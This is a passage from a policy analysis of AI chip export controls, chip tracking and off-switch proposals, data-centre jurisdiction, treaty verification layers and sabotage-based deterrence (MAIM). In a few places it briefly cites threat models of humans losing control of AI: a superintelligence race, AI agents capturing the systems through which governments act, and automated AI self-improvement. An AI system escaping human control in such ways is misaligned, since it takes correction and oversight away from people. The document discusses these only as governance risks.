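- Within a year of enactment, the Commerce Department must require exported chips to have a mechanism that can reliably verify whether someone has diverted them, "to the maximum extent practicable".
- Within a year, it must also issue a rule that requires a report to BIS whenever the mechanism fails to confirm that a chip is where it should be, after a reasonable time for repairs.
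- Within two years, it must assess stronger mechanisms. It then has up to two more years in which it may require them.

The second duty in the March text would sensibly require sellers to report a chip that stops responding. An earlier version of the bill, as CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* describes it, called for exporters to report credible evidence of diversion or tampering, and a chip that stops responding is hardly credible evidence of either.

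The bill lets Commerce make the most important choice, which is what counts as a mechanism. Commerce could choose pings or periodic audits at the buyer's site, and a rule that relied on audits would require no change to the chip. Commerce may also keep a record of the location and user of every exported chip, but doesn't have to.

Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, objects mainly to the pace. The May 2025 version gave Commerce 180 days for the first two duties and a year for the assessment, and it obliged the department to require any stronger mechanisms it found appropriate. If the March text became law at the end of 2026, the basic duty could take effect as late as December 2027 and the stronger one in late 2030. Rehman also wants inspections at random or at short notice, so that nobody can move incriminating objects beforehand. Inspectors of exported chips would instead be checking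 for missing hardware, and an operator with a month's warning could borrow servers to fill the racks. Checking serial numbers would catch that, and random visits would make it harder to arrange.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents Nvidia and other chip companies, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who co-sponsored the bill, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had said "yeah, of course we can do this" in technical discussions, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked it to confirm Foster's account.

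This is one side's memory of a private conversation, from a politician who wants the bill to pass, but it agrees with the independent work. IAPS and CSET both consider timing checks workable, and chips like the H100 can already sign statements about themselves. The association's three adjectives also mean different things. "Untested" is fair for a system that would cover the whole export trade, but "infeasible" looks weak.

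Tech Policy Press objects more broadly that real-time tracking is not feasible at scale, because chips are inside servers in opaque facilities, and that making sense of the data would take vast infrastructure and reliable help from other countries. Some of these objections don't apply, because a ping only has to show, every so often, that the chip is not in China. It doesn't have to map the inside of a data centre or follow a chip from hour to hour. The point about other countries is much stronger. If a batch of chips goes silent in Malaysia, for example, an American official can't just walk into the building, and Avellar says that these methods detect breaches but don't enforce anything.

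Other critics fear surveillance, and some compare the bill to the Clipper Chip, a 1990s encryption device with a back door for the US government. The CAIS Action Fund, which supports the bill, replies that a location check gives nobody access to the owner's data, and that the seller keeps the location records unless it has a problem to report. This weakens the comparison with Clipper but raises a concern about enforcement, because companies that profit from the sales would see the evidence first. A seller that finds chips missing might hesitate to report a customer it doesn't want to lose.

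IAPS also makes a commercial argument for tracking, suggesting that it could reduce the need for broad bans on whole countries. The Diffusion Rule limited exports to dozens of states partly because the US government couldn't tell an honest Malaysian or Emirati buyer from a front company. If the government could reliably check where chips were, it could allow more sales to both countries and investigate any chips that stopped responding to location checks.

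### Into the defence bill

In July 2026, supporters of the Chip Security Act moved to attach it and two other chip measures to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Beijing denounced the package as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Such attempts can fail late in the process, as in 2025, when Nvidia, with White House support, got a similar measure removed from that year's defence bill.

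This time Nvidia was in a weaker position. A federal indictment alleges that Megaspeed, a Singapore-based Nvidia customer, helped divert Nvidia's technology to China. Megaspeed denies this. Senators questioned Huang about diversion on 3 December, and support for the bills grew in both parties, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026).

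On 8 December a senior House Republican released the negotiated text, the House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). It contains all three measures. Shepardson and Freifeld (2026), in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*, describe their effect:

- The Chip Security Act would require businesses to track their chips.
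- The AI Overwatch Act would give Congress power over exports of advanced chips. The package would ban sales of Blackwell chips to China for 18 months.
- The MATCH Act would press allies to sell China less chipmaking equipment, though in a softer form than its sponsors first proposed.

The package would also make Commerce require licences for remote access to AI chips, since location checks can't detect such access. As of 9 December the bill was not law, but the House could vote on it within days, and The Business Times expected Congress to pass it.

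### The same chips under different rules

The controls have worked on the companies that obey them without officials having to know where any chip was. Nvidia redesigned its products twice to stay within the rules, because it is a large company with a great deal to lose in American courts. This is hard to reconcile with a strong version of the claim that strategy and law depend on physical control of hardware.

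The claim is much stronger further down the supply chain. A reseller with a rented office and three employees can close the week after a shipment leaves, so fines don't deter it. Hundreds of thousands of chips seem to have reached China through such gaps in enforcement, and once they are there, the US has almost no legal power over them. Remote disabling could change that, but the tracking duties in the March text only require reporting. Better knowledge of where chips are would make smuggling riskier and slower, but investigators would still need help from the local government.

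But the largest changes since 2022 came from government decisions, not smuggling. The US government restricted a class of chips, rewrote the definition a year later, drew up a worldwide system of controls and dropped it, and then agreed to allow sales to China of the H200, which it had previously withheld. In November 2026, about 600,000 H200s, more than the estimated total that smugglers moved in two years, were waiting in Hong Kong because of a decision in Beijing. A perfect tracking system would have reported where these chips were, but it would not have affected whether either government wanted them to cross the border.

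A limit on exports can fail because people evade it or because the government reverses it, and control of hardware helps only with evasion. If the defence bill passes, its ban on Blackwell sales will expire in mid-2028, and Congress will then have to decide again whether to restrict the same chips.

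## Legal authority and actual control over data centres

Once an exported chip is running in a data centre abroad, several governments may have a legal claim on it. The country where the data centre is located can make rules for everyone inside its borders. The operator's home country can give orders to the operator, and the chip supplier's home country to the supplier. But a government with a valid claim may still have no way to enforce it at the data centre.

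### Territory and nationality

Jurisdiction is a state's legal right to make and enforce rules, and international law recognises several grounds for it. Under the territorial principle, a state has jurisdiction over conduct that takes place on its territory or has substantial effects there. Under the nationality principle, it has jurisdiction over its own citizens and companies even when they act abroad.

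*How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) applies the nationality principle to data centres. If a US company operates a site in Norway, the US government has no authority over the territory but can give orders to the company, which serves as a "jurisdictional hook". The operator could keep records for the government, check AI developers' claims about their computing, or cut off a customer who breaks a rule. The United States and China already have laws that compel their companies to hand over data on request, wherever the companies store it.

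Norway has a territorial claim to the same site, and a third country may also claim authority because the stored data belong to its citizens. The two principles don't settle which claim comes first. In practice, a state can regulate its companies abroad but can't send its police into a foreign building without the host's consent. According to Richardson and colleagues, whether a claim leads to control depends on enforcement power, the company's cooperation and existing international agreements.

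### Land, operators, chips, software and keys

Governments often talk about "compute sovereignty" without specifying what they want to control. *AI Compute Sovereignty* (Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, 2025) divides it into three levels: how much AI compute is on a country's territory, the nationality of the companies that own the data centres, and the nationality of those that supply the chips. The paper examines nine public cloud companies, which together have about 70% of the world market.

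ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports that the nine companies had 225 cloud regions (clusters of large, connected data centres), 132 of which had AI chips. Those 132 were in 33 countries, 24 of which had chips suitable for training. Brazil was the only one in South America, and South Africa the only one in Africa.

Only the United States, China and a handful of European countries had AI cloud regions run by their own companies. Only the United States and China have their own chip suppliers, according to Voronoi's *The World's AI Compute Hubs*. The census counts a region with 1,000 chips the same as one with 100,000 and leaves out smaller local cloud companies, so it is better evidence of who depends on whom than of how much computing power each country has.

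Control also depends on software and encryption keys. *Digital Sovereignty as a Quality Attribute for Software Architectures* (2026) argues that the location of a cloud company's machines may matter less to a customer than who can administer them, access them and approve changes. S&P Global's *Compute sovereignty* treats encryption keys as crucial to an owner's control of its data, because nobody can read encrypted files without them. But a hospital that holds the keys to its records still loses its service if the operator closes its account.

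| What a state controls | What it can do quickly | What it can't do alone |
|---|---|---|
| Land and power supply | Cut the electricity, enter the building, seize the chips | Read encrypted files or use the operator's software |
| Operator | Close accounts, stop jobs, copy records | Keep the site running if the host objects |
| Chip supplier | Refuse new chips, spare parts and updates | Stop installed chips that have no remote control |
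| Management software | Withhold updates, change who can administer the machines | Supply power or chips |
| Encryption keys | Keep others from reading stored data | Keep the service running |

In *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty*, Cruzes (2026) distinguishes legal sovereignty (jurisdiction, compliance and formal ownership) from operational sovereignty (the ability to observe a system and to make, check and carry out decisions about it). For example, a ministry might own every chip in a domestic data centre but manage the site through a foreign vendor's software. It would see only the readings the vendor passed on, and could enforce its policies only as long as the vendor's system carried them out. Cruzes, a network engineer, recommends open standards for the readings and locally maintained control software. Because outsiders could use legal pressure to have records altered or deleted, Cruzes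 also suggests storing digital fingerprints of the records in a ledger shared by several parties.

Cruzes argues that a weakness at any layer limits control at the layers above it, however sound those are. This makes sense for a government that wants to keep a data centre running, because that takes power, cooling, chips, software and staff. It is less true of a government that wants to shut one down, because officials can have the electricity cut off even if they can't see what the chips are doing.

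Companies now sell products that promise sovereignty. Stanford HAI's *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* examines products from Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon's cloud business and OpenAI, and finds that they often change how a country depends on foreign suppliers. For example, a local firm might hold the keys and employ the staff while the updates still come from abroad.

A government with all of these forms of control might still lose them in practice. Sahoo and Shenk (2026) argue in *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* that authorities could keep their legal powers but lose control if AI agents run the systems through which those authorities act.

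### Who operates data centres outside the United States

To estimate how far the nationality principle might reach, Richardson and colleagues compiled a list of 775 data centre projects outside the United States. They asked the AI search tool Perplexity whether each of 193 countries had any "sovereign compute projects", such as data centres, supercomputers or partnerships with large companies. Where this gave no clear answer, they searched Google and industry databases. They reviewed all entries by hand and took nothing directly from the AI's summaries.

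The search ended in the third quarter of 2024. It covered existing and planned projects in 123 countries, with a total reported investment of $360 billion. For each project, the researchers recorded 26 variables, including its owner, funders and operator. They counted a company as an operator if it ran the site or provided cloud services. They started from a list of well-known cloud companies, then checked each case and left out companies that had supplied only money or hardware.

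| Operator | Projects | Investment | AI projects | AI investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US company | 18% | 48% | 27% | 56% |
| Chinese company | 8% | 5% | 6% | 0% |
| Domestic company (outside China) | 10% | 11% | 16% | 19% |
| Other foreign company | 12% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| None identified | 53% | 36% | 48% | 25% |

US companies operate fewer than a fifth of the projects but almost half by value, so their average project is about four times as expensive as the average of the rest. Measured by value, they were the only identified operators in 26 countries, and Chinese companies were the only ones in eight.

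More than half of the projects have no identified operator (bottom row), perhaps partly because planned data centres often haven't announced one. This is a serious gap. The US share of investment is 48% if none of the unidentified operators are American and 84% if all of them are. Among projects with a known operator, it is 75%.

Richardson and colleagues also estimate the US government's reach over the whole world's compute. They start with a figure from Synergy Research Group, which puts 54% of capacity inside the United States, and add the US-operated share of the rest:

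0.54 + (0.46 × 0.48) = 76%

Using 84% instead of 48% would raise the result to 93%. The result could also be lower than 76%, because China publishes little about its data centres and few of them are likely to have US operators. The calculation also combines two different measures, since Synergy's figure covers the very large data centres of the biggest cloud and internet companies, while the 48% is a share of money, some of it for sites not yet built.

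The paper overstates foreign companies' share of the investment. It gives about 53%, the sum of the US and Chinese shares, but most of the Chinese companies' 5% is inside China, where they aren't foreign. Only 1% of the total is Chinese investment elsewhere, so the foreign share is closer to 49%.

Investment roughly indicates a project's size but is a poor guide to how many chips it has. If one $1 billion project spends 60% of its budget on chips and another spends 20%, then at $34,000 a chip the first gets about 17,600 chips and the second about 5,900. Richardson and colleagues mention bulk discounts and national differences in building and import costs as further sources of error. About 12% of the projects had also had serious setbacks, such as delays or cancellation.

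The wording of the search question may also have affected the results. A question about sovereign projects and partnerships with large companies is likely to find projects that governments advertise, and may miss ordinary commercial data centres. The data are also getting old. Syed, Silaghi and colleagues (2026), in *The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty*, count more than $200 billion of state-led AI commitments in the Global South between 2024 and 2026. If most of these came after the 2024 search ended, the search would have missed them.

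Even with these problems, the study makes it hard to believe that a country gains full control of its computing by having data centres built at home. It also suggests that US chip suppliers have a wider reach than US operators, since an American company had designed the chips in every AI project where the researchers could identify them. Richardson and colleagues consider operators the second most far-reaching lever the United States has over AI abroad, after export controls. Operators have the advantage of being able to act on chips already in place. But a host government that has seen a foreign operator cut off its customers will probably look for a different operator next time.

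### One data centre and three governments

Suppose the licensed training run described earlier, with 32,000 chips and 41 megawatts, takes place in country A. The operator is from country B. The chip supplier is from country C and cannot control the chips remotely. The developer is 30 days into a 90-day run when the governments start to disagree.

If A orders the run to stop and B tells the operator to continue, A will prevail because it can disconnect the site from the grid and, if the backup generators start, send in the police. B's courts may fine the operator for obeying A, but that will not restore the power. A can enforce its law this way without special functions in the chips, which manufacturers have yet to build.

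If B orders the run to stop and A wants it to continue, B will probably prevail at first, because engineers at the operator's headquarters can lock the developer out within minutes. A can seize the building, but the passwords and management software may be in B. A's engineers might be able to wipe the machines and install other software, which could take weeks. A would then have $1.1 billion of chips it had not paid for, and both B's government and the operator would have to consider that loss before acting. A company with most of its business in B will usually obey B, but one with half of its data centres in A might hesitate.

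If C orders the run to stop, it can have its supplier refuse spare parts and new chips, but this will have little effect on the run. If 5% of chips fail each year, only about 260 of the 32,000 will fail in the remaining 60 days, and the developer will finish. Cutting off supplies would matter more over several years, as the chips wore out and became obsolete.

B can also order the operator to copy the developer's files and hand them over, and A may never find out that its law has been broken. Encryption helps if only the developer has the keys, but it protects stored files better than a training run because the machines normally have to decrypt data to calculate with it.

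| Order | Who is likely to get their way |
|---|---|
| Stop the run today | A or B |
| Stop the run from C, with no remote control | Nobody soon |
| Copy the files secretly | B, unless the developer alone holds the keys |
| Keep the run going | Nobody without both A and B, and eventually C |

So stopping a data centre is much easier than keeping one running against somebody's will. A government may only have to cut the power to stop an unlicensed model, but it needs the cooperation of everybody in the chain to keep its hospitals' computing running. Portulans Institute's *Programmable Sovereignty* therefore argues that rules need fallback capacity behind them, mainly a pool of shared compute, because powerful suppliers can otherwise disregard the rules when they matter most. If A had 5,000 chips of its own in such a pool, it couldn't continue the training run, but it might keep essential services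 going during a dispute with B.

In reality, B and C are often the same country. Syed and colleagues report that OpenAI, Oracle and Nvidia are among the backers of Stargate UAE, a planned five-gigawatt campus with 2.5 million Nvidia chips. The United Arab Emirates has the land and the power supply, while the chip supplier and much of the expertise are American. Either government could badly damage the project, and this may be the strongest deterrent against either doing so.

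### Who should hold a remote off-switch

Remote control would change C's position more than anyone else's. If the chips needed a licence that expired after a few days, C could stop the run by refusing to renew it, without help from A's police or B's engineers. Supporters want this power for cases where a host government protects a dangerous project, but C could also use it in a trade dispute.

C may be able to coerce a country whose banks and hospitals run on C's chips just by threatening to switch the chips off. The June 2026 order to Anthropic showed that a government can already cut off foreign customers' access to a model by ordering the company that provides it to do so. Chips with an off-switch would extend this power to machines that the customers own, even if those machines run models the customers built themselves.

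A second fear is surveillance, because whoever decides which chips to disable will want to know who is using them and for what. A third is that too much power would be concentrated in whoever has the signing keys, which could be a government department, a faction that has taken over the government, or a thief.

These fears affected trade in 2025, before any law required an off-switch. On 31 July, China's cyberspace regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor safety risks" in the H20, a slower chip designed for the Chinese market. About two weeks earlier, the US government had allowed Nvidia to resume selling it there. *Nvidia's Jensen Huang hauled before China's cyber cops* (Tang, 2025) reports that the regulator cited unnamed American AI experts and US lawmakers' calls for chip tracking, and demanded supporting documents. Nvidia replied that its chips had no backdoors that would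 give anyone remote access or control.

There was little public evidence against the H20. In the Xinhua report carried by China Daily (2025), the regulator claims that Nvidia's tracking and remote shutdown technologies "have matured", which doesn't show that an H20 contains them. Neither report mentions a test of the chip. Still, a buyer can't easily check Nvidia's denial, because tampering at the factory is so hard to rule out. China had the same difficulty with an American chip that inspectors have with a foreign data centre, since each side has to rely on the other's account of what the hardware does.

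NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* argues against ever adding such controls. Its best point is that with an off-switch, one stolen key or overlooked flaw could affect a huge number of machines at once. It cites the Clipper Chip, in which researchers found basic flaws, and compares an off-switch to a remote control that a car dealer keeps for the customer's parking brake.

Other parts of Nvidia's argument are weaker. Nvidia lists medical scanners, air-traffic radar and games consoles among the things that use its processors, but most proposals concern high-end chips for AI data centres. Nvidia also objects to secret backdoors, but a regulator could publish the design of a licensing system and tell every buyer about it. Nvidia accepts optional software that the user controls, such as a phone's remote-wipe feature, though a licence imposed as a condition of sale would be less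 voluntary than that. Nvidia also has a commercial interest in the matter, because foreign customers may prefer a chip that the US government cannot turn off.

American lawmakers have tried to keep tracking separate from disabling. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* quotes a clause saying the bill may not be interpreted as requiring a kill switch or a mechanism that restricts a chip to certain places. Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* points out that the bill's study of stronger mechanisms would cover a kill switch. Both descriptions can be accurate, and a foreign buyer planning a data centre for the next ten years will probably care about the study as well as the clause.

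### Requiring several states to agree

One way to limit abuse is to require several parties to approve any use of the control, as Gomes proposes. The parties could be states. Cryptographers can split a signing key into five shares so that any three, but no fewer, can produce a valid signature.

Imagine that five states each hold a share. In a typical dispute, each has a 10% chance of voting to disable chips for a bad reason, such as commercial advantage. When there is a good reason, each has an 80% chance of voting to disable them. If the states decide independently:

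| Votes needed to disable | Chance of a wrongful shutdown | Chance that a justified one goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 41% | 99.97% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.9% | 94% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.001% | 33% |

Requiring three votes out of five seems a good compromise, but the result depends heavily on whether the members vote independently. If three of the five are close allies and always vote together, the chance of a wrongful shutdown rises back to 10%, the same as for a single state. Adding a sixth and seventh member from the same alliance would not help.

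The type of control matters just as much. In the table, states vote to switch chips off, whereas with an expiring licence they vote to keep chips on, and a state that doesn't vote counts as refusing. A rule that all five must sign each renewal would therefore let any one of them stop the chips, which corresponds to the 41% in the top row. A state could also cause a shutdown by accident, for example if a change of government left nobody authorised to sign.

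The United States has no obvious reason to share with an international committee a power that it might be able to keep for itself. Foreign buyers might trust the chips more if it did, but Nvidia would get most of that benefit. China and countries that host large data centres would want seats on the committee, and countries without one would be subject to the decisions of a committee rather than a single government. The committee would also have to act quickly, since a 90-day training run would leave little time for negotiation.

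Splitting the key wouldn't be enough by itself either. If the manufacturer could replace the committee's key through a firmware update, the government that controls the manufacturer would still control the chips. The five states would therefore have to approve updates as well, including urgent security repairs. Even a perfect voting system would protect A only from a remote shutdown ordered by C. A could still cut off the developer's electricity without anyone's approval.

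## Treaties, deterrence and the verification they need

Only the government that controls the territory can cut off a data centre's power, so the United States can't do it to a site in Inner Mongolia. Rival powers are also unlikely to let each other's companies run their most important sites, so neither can give the operator an order. Each has to secure the other's restraint by promising something in return or making threats.

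Control of hardware affects how credible such promises and threats are. A government that promises not to train any model above 10^26 operations is more believable if it lets inspectors look at its chips. A government that threatens to sabotage a rival's project is more frightening if it would know when the project had gone too far. But the same decision can make a state's threats more credible and its promises less so. A state that spreads its chips over many underground sites protects them from sabotage and can threaten more convincingly to race ahead, but it loses the easiest way to prove that it has stopped.

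### When restraint needs checking

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual argument for verification. If a state holds back on AI while its rival carries on, the state falls behind and may still suffer the disaster it wanted to prevent, because the rival's model can cause it. So a state will hold back only if it is confident that its rival is doing the same, and rivals who don't trust each other need a way to check.

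As evidence, they point out that American and Chinese lawmakers both seem to have backed away from stricter rules for fear of falling behind the other country. But technology lobbyists had pushed this argument in Congress, and companies that dislike regulation might push it even if verification worked perfectly.

Whether a state needs to check depends on how dangerous it is to race. Suppose two states can each race or hold back. A state that races alone gains 4 units, and a state that its rival leaves behind loses 10. Each state that races also adds a chance, p, of a disaster that costs both of them 100. The advantage of racing over holding back is then:

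if the rival holds back: 4 − 100p

if the rival races: 10 − 100p

| Value of p | Best choice if the rival holds back | Best choice if the rival races | What checking achieves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | Race | Race | Helps only if cheating has consequences |
| 6% | Hold back | Race | May be enough by itself |
| 12% | Hold back | Hold back | Nothing, since neither state wants to race |

The argument for verification applies best to the 6% case, because each state would hold back if it knew the other was doing so. In the 2% case, both states race even though both would be better off if neither did.

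Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman used game theory to argue that a race to superintelligence (AI far better than people at nearly everything) defeats its own purpose, according to the Washington Examiner's *Mutually assured malfunction and the new AI cold war*. They expect the race to raise the risks of war between great powers and of losing control of the AI, and to undermine liberal democracy. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* (2025) uses the atomic bomb as a precedent. The United States was the only country with the bomb for four years, but the arms race that followed brought it closer to destruction than it had ever been.

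A government that believes this can hold back without a treaty. But nobody can measure p, and that government's rival may think it is 2%. In its game-theory model, RAND deliberately takes no position on whether the benefits of being first outweigh the risks.

A state doesn't need to inspect a rival that lacks the chips to compete in an AI race, which is one reason to restrict chip exports.

Verification can also deter cheating without being perfect. In the 2% case, suppose that a state which catches its rival cheating starts to race as well. The cheating state gains 2 if it isn't caught and loses 4 if it is, so it does worse on average by cheating once the chance of detection exceeds one in three. The required chance rises with the prize a government expects from racing alone. If that prize is 100 instead of 4, because the government expects permanent military dominance, the chance of detection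 has to exceed 96%.

### Accounting for large-scale computing

Baker and colleagues consider only AI development and deployment that uses thousands of high-end AI chips for several months. They want to verify rules about the models, data and code involved. For example, a treaty might require developers, before they deploy a frontier model widely, to test whether it helps people obtain weapons of mass destruction. The verification methods have to work against a state determined to hide its breaches, and they must not reveal model weights or other secrets.

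The researchers reviewed published work, sketched how each method might operate, looked for ways around it, and interviewed 18 experts about their findings, in fields including computer security, hardware and international relations. The interviews could reveal mistakes in the designs, but they could not replace testing attacks on working equipment, much of which does not yet exist.

Owners and users of large clusters would first declare what they have and what they do with it, preferably through technology that keeps the details confidential. An inspecting body would then have four questions to answer:

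- Did the chips do the work that the developer declared?
- Does that work comply with the rules?
- Are known data centres doing other work that nobody has declared?
- Does anyone have undeclared data centres, or large numbers of scattered chips?

Verification has to answer all of these questions well, because a cheat needs only one weak answer to exploit. If inspectors would catch 90% of false declarations but only 20% of hidden data centres, a rational cheat will hide a data centre.

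Baker and colleagues use "layer" for a set of similar methods that together answer all four questions. They describe six layers, any of which could in principle verify compliance without the others:

| Layer | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Features in the chips | Chips sign records of what they ran, and might refuse forbidden work | Attackers can probably get around the security of current chips |
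| Network taps | Devices sample the data passing between chips and compare it with the declarations | The strongest version needs redesigned hardware next to the chips |
| Analog sensors | Devices measure power use and other physical signals, while trusted chips repeat parts of the declared work | Small amounts of undeclared work may escape notice |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff can report breaches safely and may get a reward | Loyal or frightened staff may say nothing |
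| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Staff may lie convincingly |
| National intelligence | States use spies, intercepted messages and hacking | Other countries can't easily confirm what they find |

The layers that rely on people could start soonest, but Baker and colleagues are unsure how reliable those layers would be. They expect that cheaters could get around the layers that rely on chips, taps or sensors until research makes substantial progress.

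Chips' poor security record is a large part of the problem. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke a certified Intel security module. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities discovered during 2024 in its own and AMD's technologies for protecting data and verifying software. Engineers often can't repair a fault in finished hardware, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. But some of the technology already works. The UK's AI Security Institute has used existing chip features to run confidential safety tests with Anthropic in a pilot programme.

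Taps and sensors avoid some of these difficulties, since engineers could fit many of them to existing data centres and both sides could examine the designs. The two sides could jointly guard a small computing cluster that analyses the results. The inspecting side would supply and run the machines, while the inspected side would control the room and any information leaving it, which might be only "pass" or "fail".

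Sensors would still leave a margin of error. If it were 5%, a country with a million chips could hide the work of 50,000, more than enough for the 90-day licensed run described earlier.

Whistleblowers might report a project that fell within that margin. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google listed 1,254 to Gemini. If 300 people know about a breach and each independently has a 1% chance of reporting it, there is a 95% chance that at least one will. That falls to 26% if only 30 people know, or if 300 know but vetting has cut each person's chance of reporting to 0.1%. Baker and colleagues also expect automation to reduce the number of people needed.

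### Independent defences with a common enemy

Suppose whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence each catch half of all breaches. If they are independent, together they catch about 88%.

But Baker and colleagues call their six layers only "largely independent". A security service that watches a project's staff can silence whistleblowers, coach interviewees and catch foreign spies. If it defeats all three of these layers in 40% of cases, the chance of detection falls to 53%. Hardware checks would be most valuable in those cases, because intimidation doesn't affect sensors. But people also protect the hardware checks, because a state needs engineers to tamper with thousands of chips, and any of them might reveal it.

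Three of the six verification layers need no new hardware, and intelligence agencies can begin without the other side's consent. This is awkward for a strong version of the claim that strategy and law depend on physical control of hardware. Still, all six layers are ways of accounting for AI chips, even when the evidence comes from a person. Baker and colleagues chose to count chips because electricity has too many other uses, while data and algorithms take up too little space. So this kind of verification requires inspectors to count the hardware, but not to control it.

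Control matters more once inspectors find a breach. Baker and colleagues leave enforcement to governments, which could respond with sanctions, export controls, breaking the treaty themselves, or attacks. Similarly, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) looks for nuclear violations and refers serious cases to states, mainly through the UN Security Council. A state can refuse to let inspectors in, but a treaty can treat that refusal as a violation.

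### Four regimes built on compute

Several proposals would use compute to impose limits as well as to check them. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* proposes a "Compute Pause Button" that would stop anyone from training models above a certain size. In Keep the Future Human's *How to not build AGI*, Anthony Aguirre proposes worldwide caps to prevent superintelligence. One draft treaty would place AI chip production under international monitoring. Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes national regulation based on compute, an international agency, an agreement on chips modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), and a US-led partnership with allies to develop frontier AI.

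| Proposal | What it asks of hardware | What remains if that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Compute Pause Button | Chips that limit operations, connections and the models they run | Tracking and export controls, which its authors think are not enough |
| Aguirre | Chips that meter work, need licences and connect only to approved partners | Legal caps, liability and safety licences |
| Draft treaty | Production lines and chips that inspectors can monitor | A ban on making new AI chips |
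| Belfield | Unique chip identities and a registry, to start with | National risk assessments and international testing of models |

The Pause Button is the most exposed to a hardware failure. It compares its technical controls, chip tracking and regulation to the legs of a tripod, which is liable to collapse if one fails. It also concedes that some of the chip functions are not ready, so by its own account the full system couldn't start soon. The paper may be too strict in requiring all three parts, because export controls and customer checks could slow large projects before any chip enforced a limit.

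Aguirre would cap the total computing behind any model output at 10^27 operations, and the speed of a running model at 10^20 operations a second. The first cap is ten times the licensed run. A site as large as New Carlisle could reach it in about 36 days, even if its chips were no more efficient than H100s. Aguirre argues that the relevant chips already have the features needed for a first version of the caps. That may be true for companies that cooperate, but Baker and colleagues doubt that today's chips would withstand a hostile state.

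If the caps fail, Aguirre's main backstop is legal liability. Developers would face strict liability (liability without proof of fault) for systems that are highly capable, general and autonomous, and their executives might face criminal charges. This could deter a company, but it would do little to deter a secret military project, because the project's own government would have to allow the lawsuit. Aguirre also expects the caps to become harder to maintain, and mainly wants them to gain time.

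The draft treaty relies on the small number of factories that can make AI chips. Only members could buy the chips, under monitoring, which would give countries a reason to join. The treaty is stricter about chipmaking equipment because a chip is useful for only a few years, while a country that built up a chip industry as a member could leave and go on producing for much longer.

If governments couldn't monitor production or prevent smuggling, they could ban new AI chips. A ban would prevent many harmless uses, but it would be easier to check because inspectors would only need to know whether a factory was making AI chips, not where each chip went. Governments would still have to deal with the millions of chips already in use.

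Belfield's plan depends least on new chip technology, at least in its early stages. National regulators would begin with risk assessments before large training runs and add data-centre audits in a later phase. The chip agreement starts with identities and a registry, and it doesn't reinforce the international agency's monitoring until its fourth phase. Until the audits begin, regulators would probably have to accept much of what developers report without verifying it.

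### What a threat of sabotage has to observe

A state that can't get a treaty might try to deter its rival instead. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe a form of deterrence they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). They expect that if one state made an aggressive bid to dominate the others through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeded. Fear of sabotage would then discourage states from trying.

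*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes how sabotage might escalate, from cyberattacks and tampering with models to the destruction of data centres or chip supply chains. It adds that something like this could happen by default if states do nothing else.

For the threat to work, a state must know that a rival's project exists, where its chips are, and when it becomes dangerous enough to attack. After an attack, the state must find out whether it did enough damage. It must also be able to tell when the rival gives in, because "stop or we will attack" includes a promise not to attack a rival that stops, and the state can't reliably keep that promise if it can't see that the rival has stopped. Deterrence therefore needs much of the same information as a treaty, but the state gets less help from the rival in collecting it.

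Large data centres are fairly easy to find, but it is much harder to tell what they are doing. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) propose drawing the red line at an "intelligence recursion", in which a huge fleet of AI systems develops the next generation of AI without human researchers. They say that, by most projections, such a project would take months to years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to disrupt it.

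MIRI, a research institute that favours halting such development altogether, objects in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that automation arrives gradually. Each year's models do a little more of the research, so no single step seems worth a war. But a state that waits until the automated fleet is running may have very little time to respond. From outside, a data centre doing AI research might also look much like one answering customers' questions.

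AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) describes two ways the United States could misjudge China's AI development. It might mistake China's stockpiling of chips for a national cloud service for a bid to build superintelligence, or it might miss a new algorithm that mattered more than the number of chips. In January 2025, senior American officials said they were surprised by R1, a strong model that the Chinese company DeepSeek had developed much more cheaply than its US competitors had developed theirs.

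High stakes make mistaken attacks more likely. A state that simply weighed the costs would attack when:

belief that the project is dangerous × chance that sabotage works × loss avoided > cost of attacking

Suppose a state rates the harm it would suffer from domination by a rival at 100 units and from attacking the rival's AI project at 20, and sabotage works half the time. The state would attack once it was 40% sure that the project was dangerous. If it rated the harm from domination at 400, it would attack at 10%. Nine out of ten attacks made at 10% confidence would hit projects that posed no such threat. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) criticise MAIM along these lines in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, and fear a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

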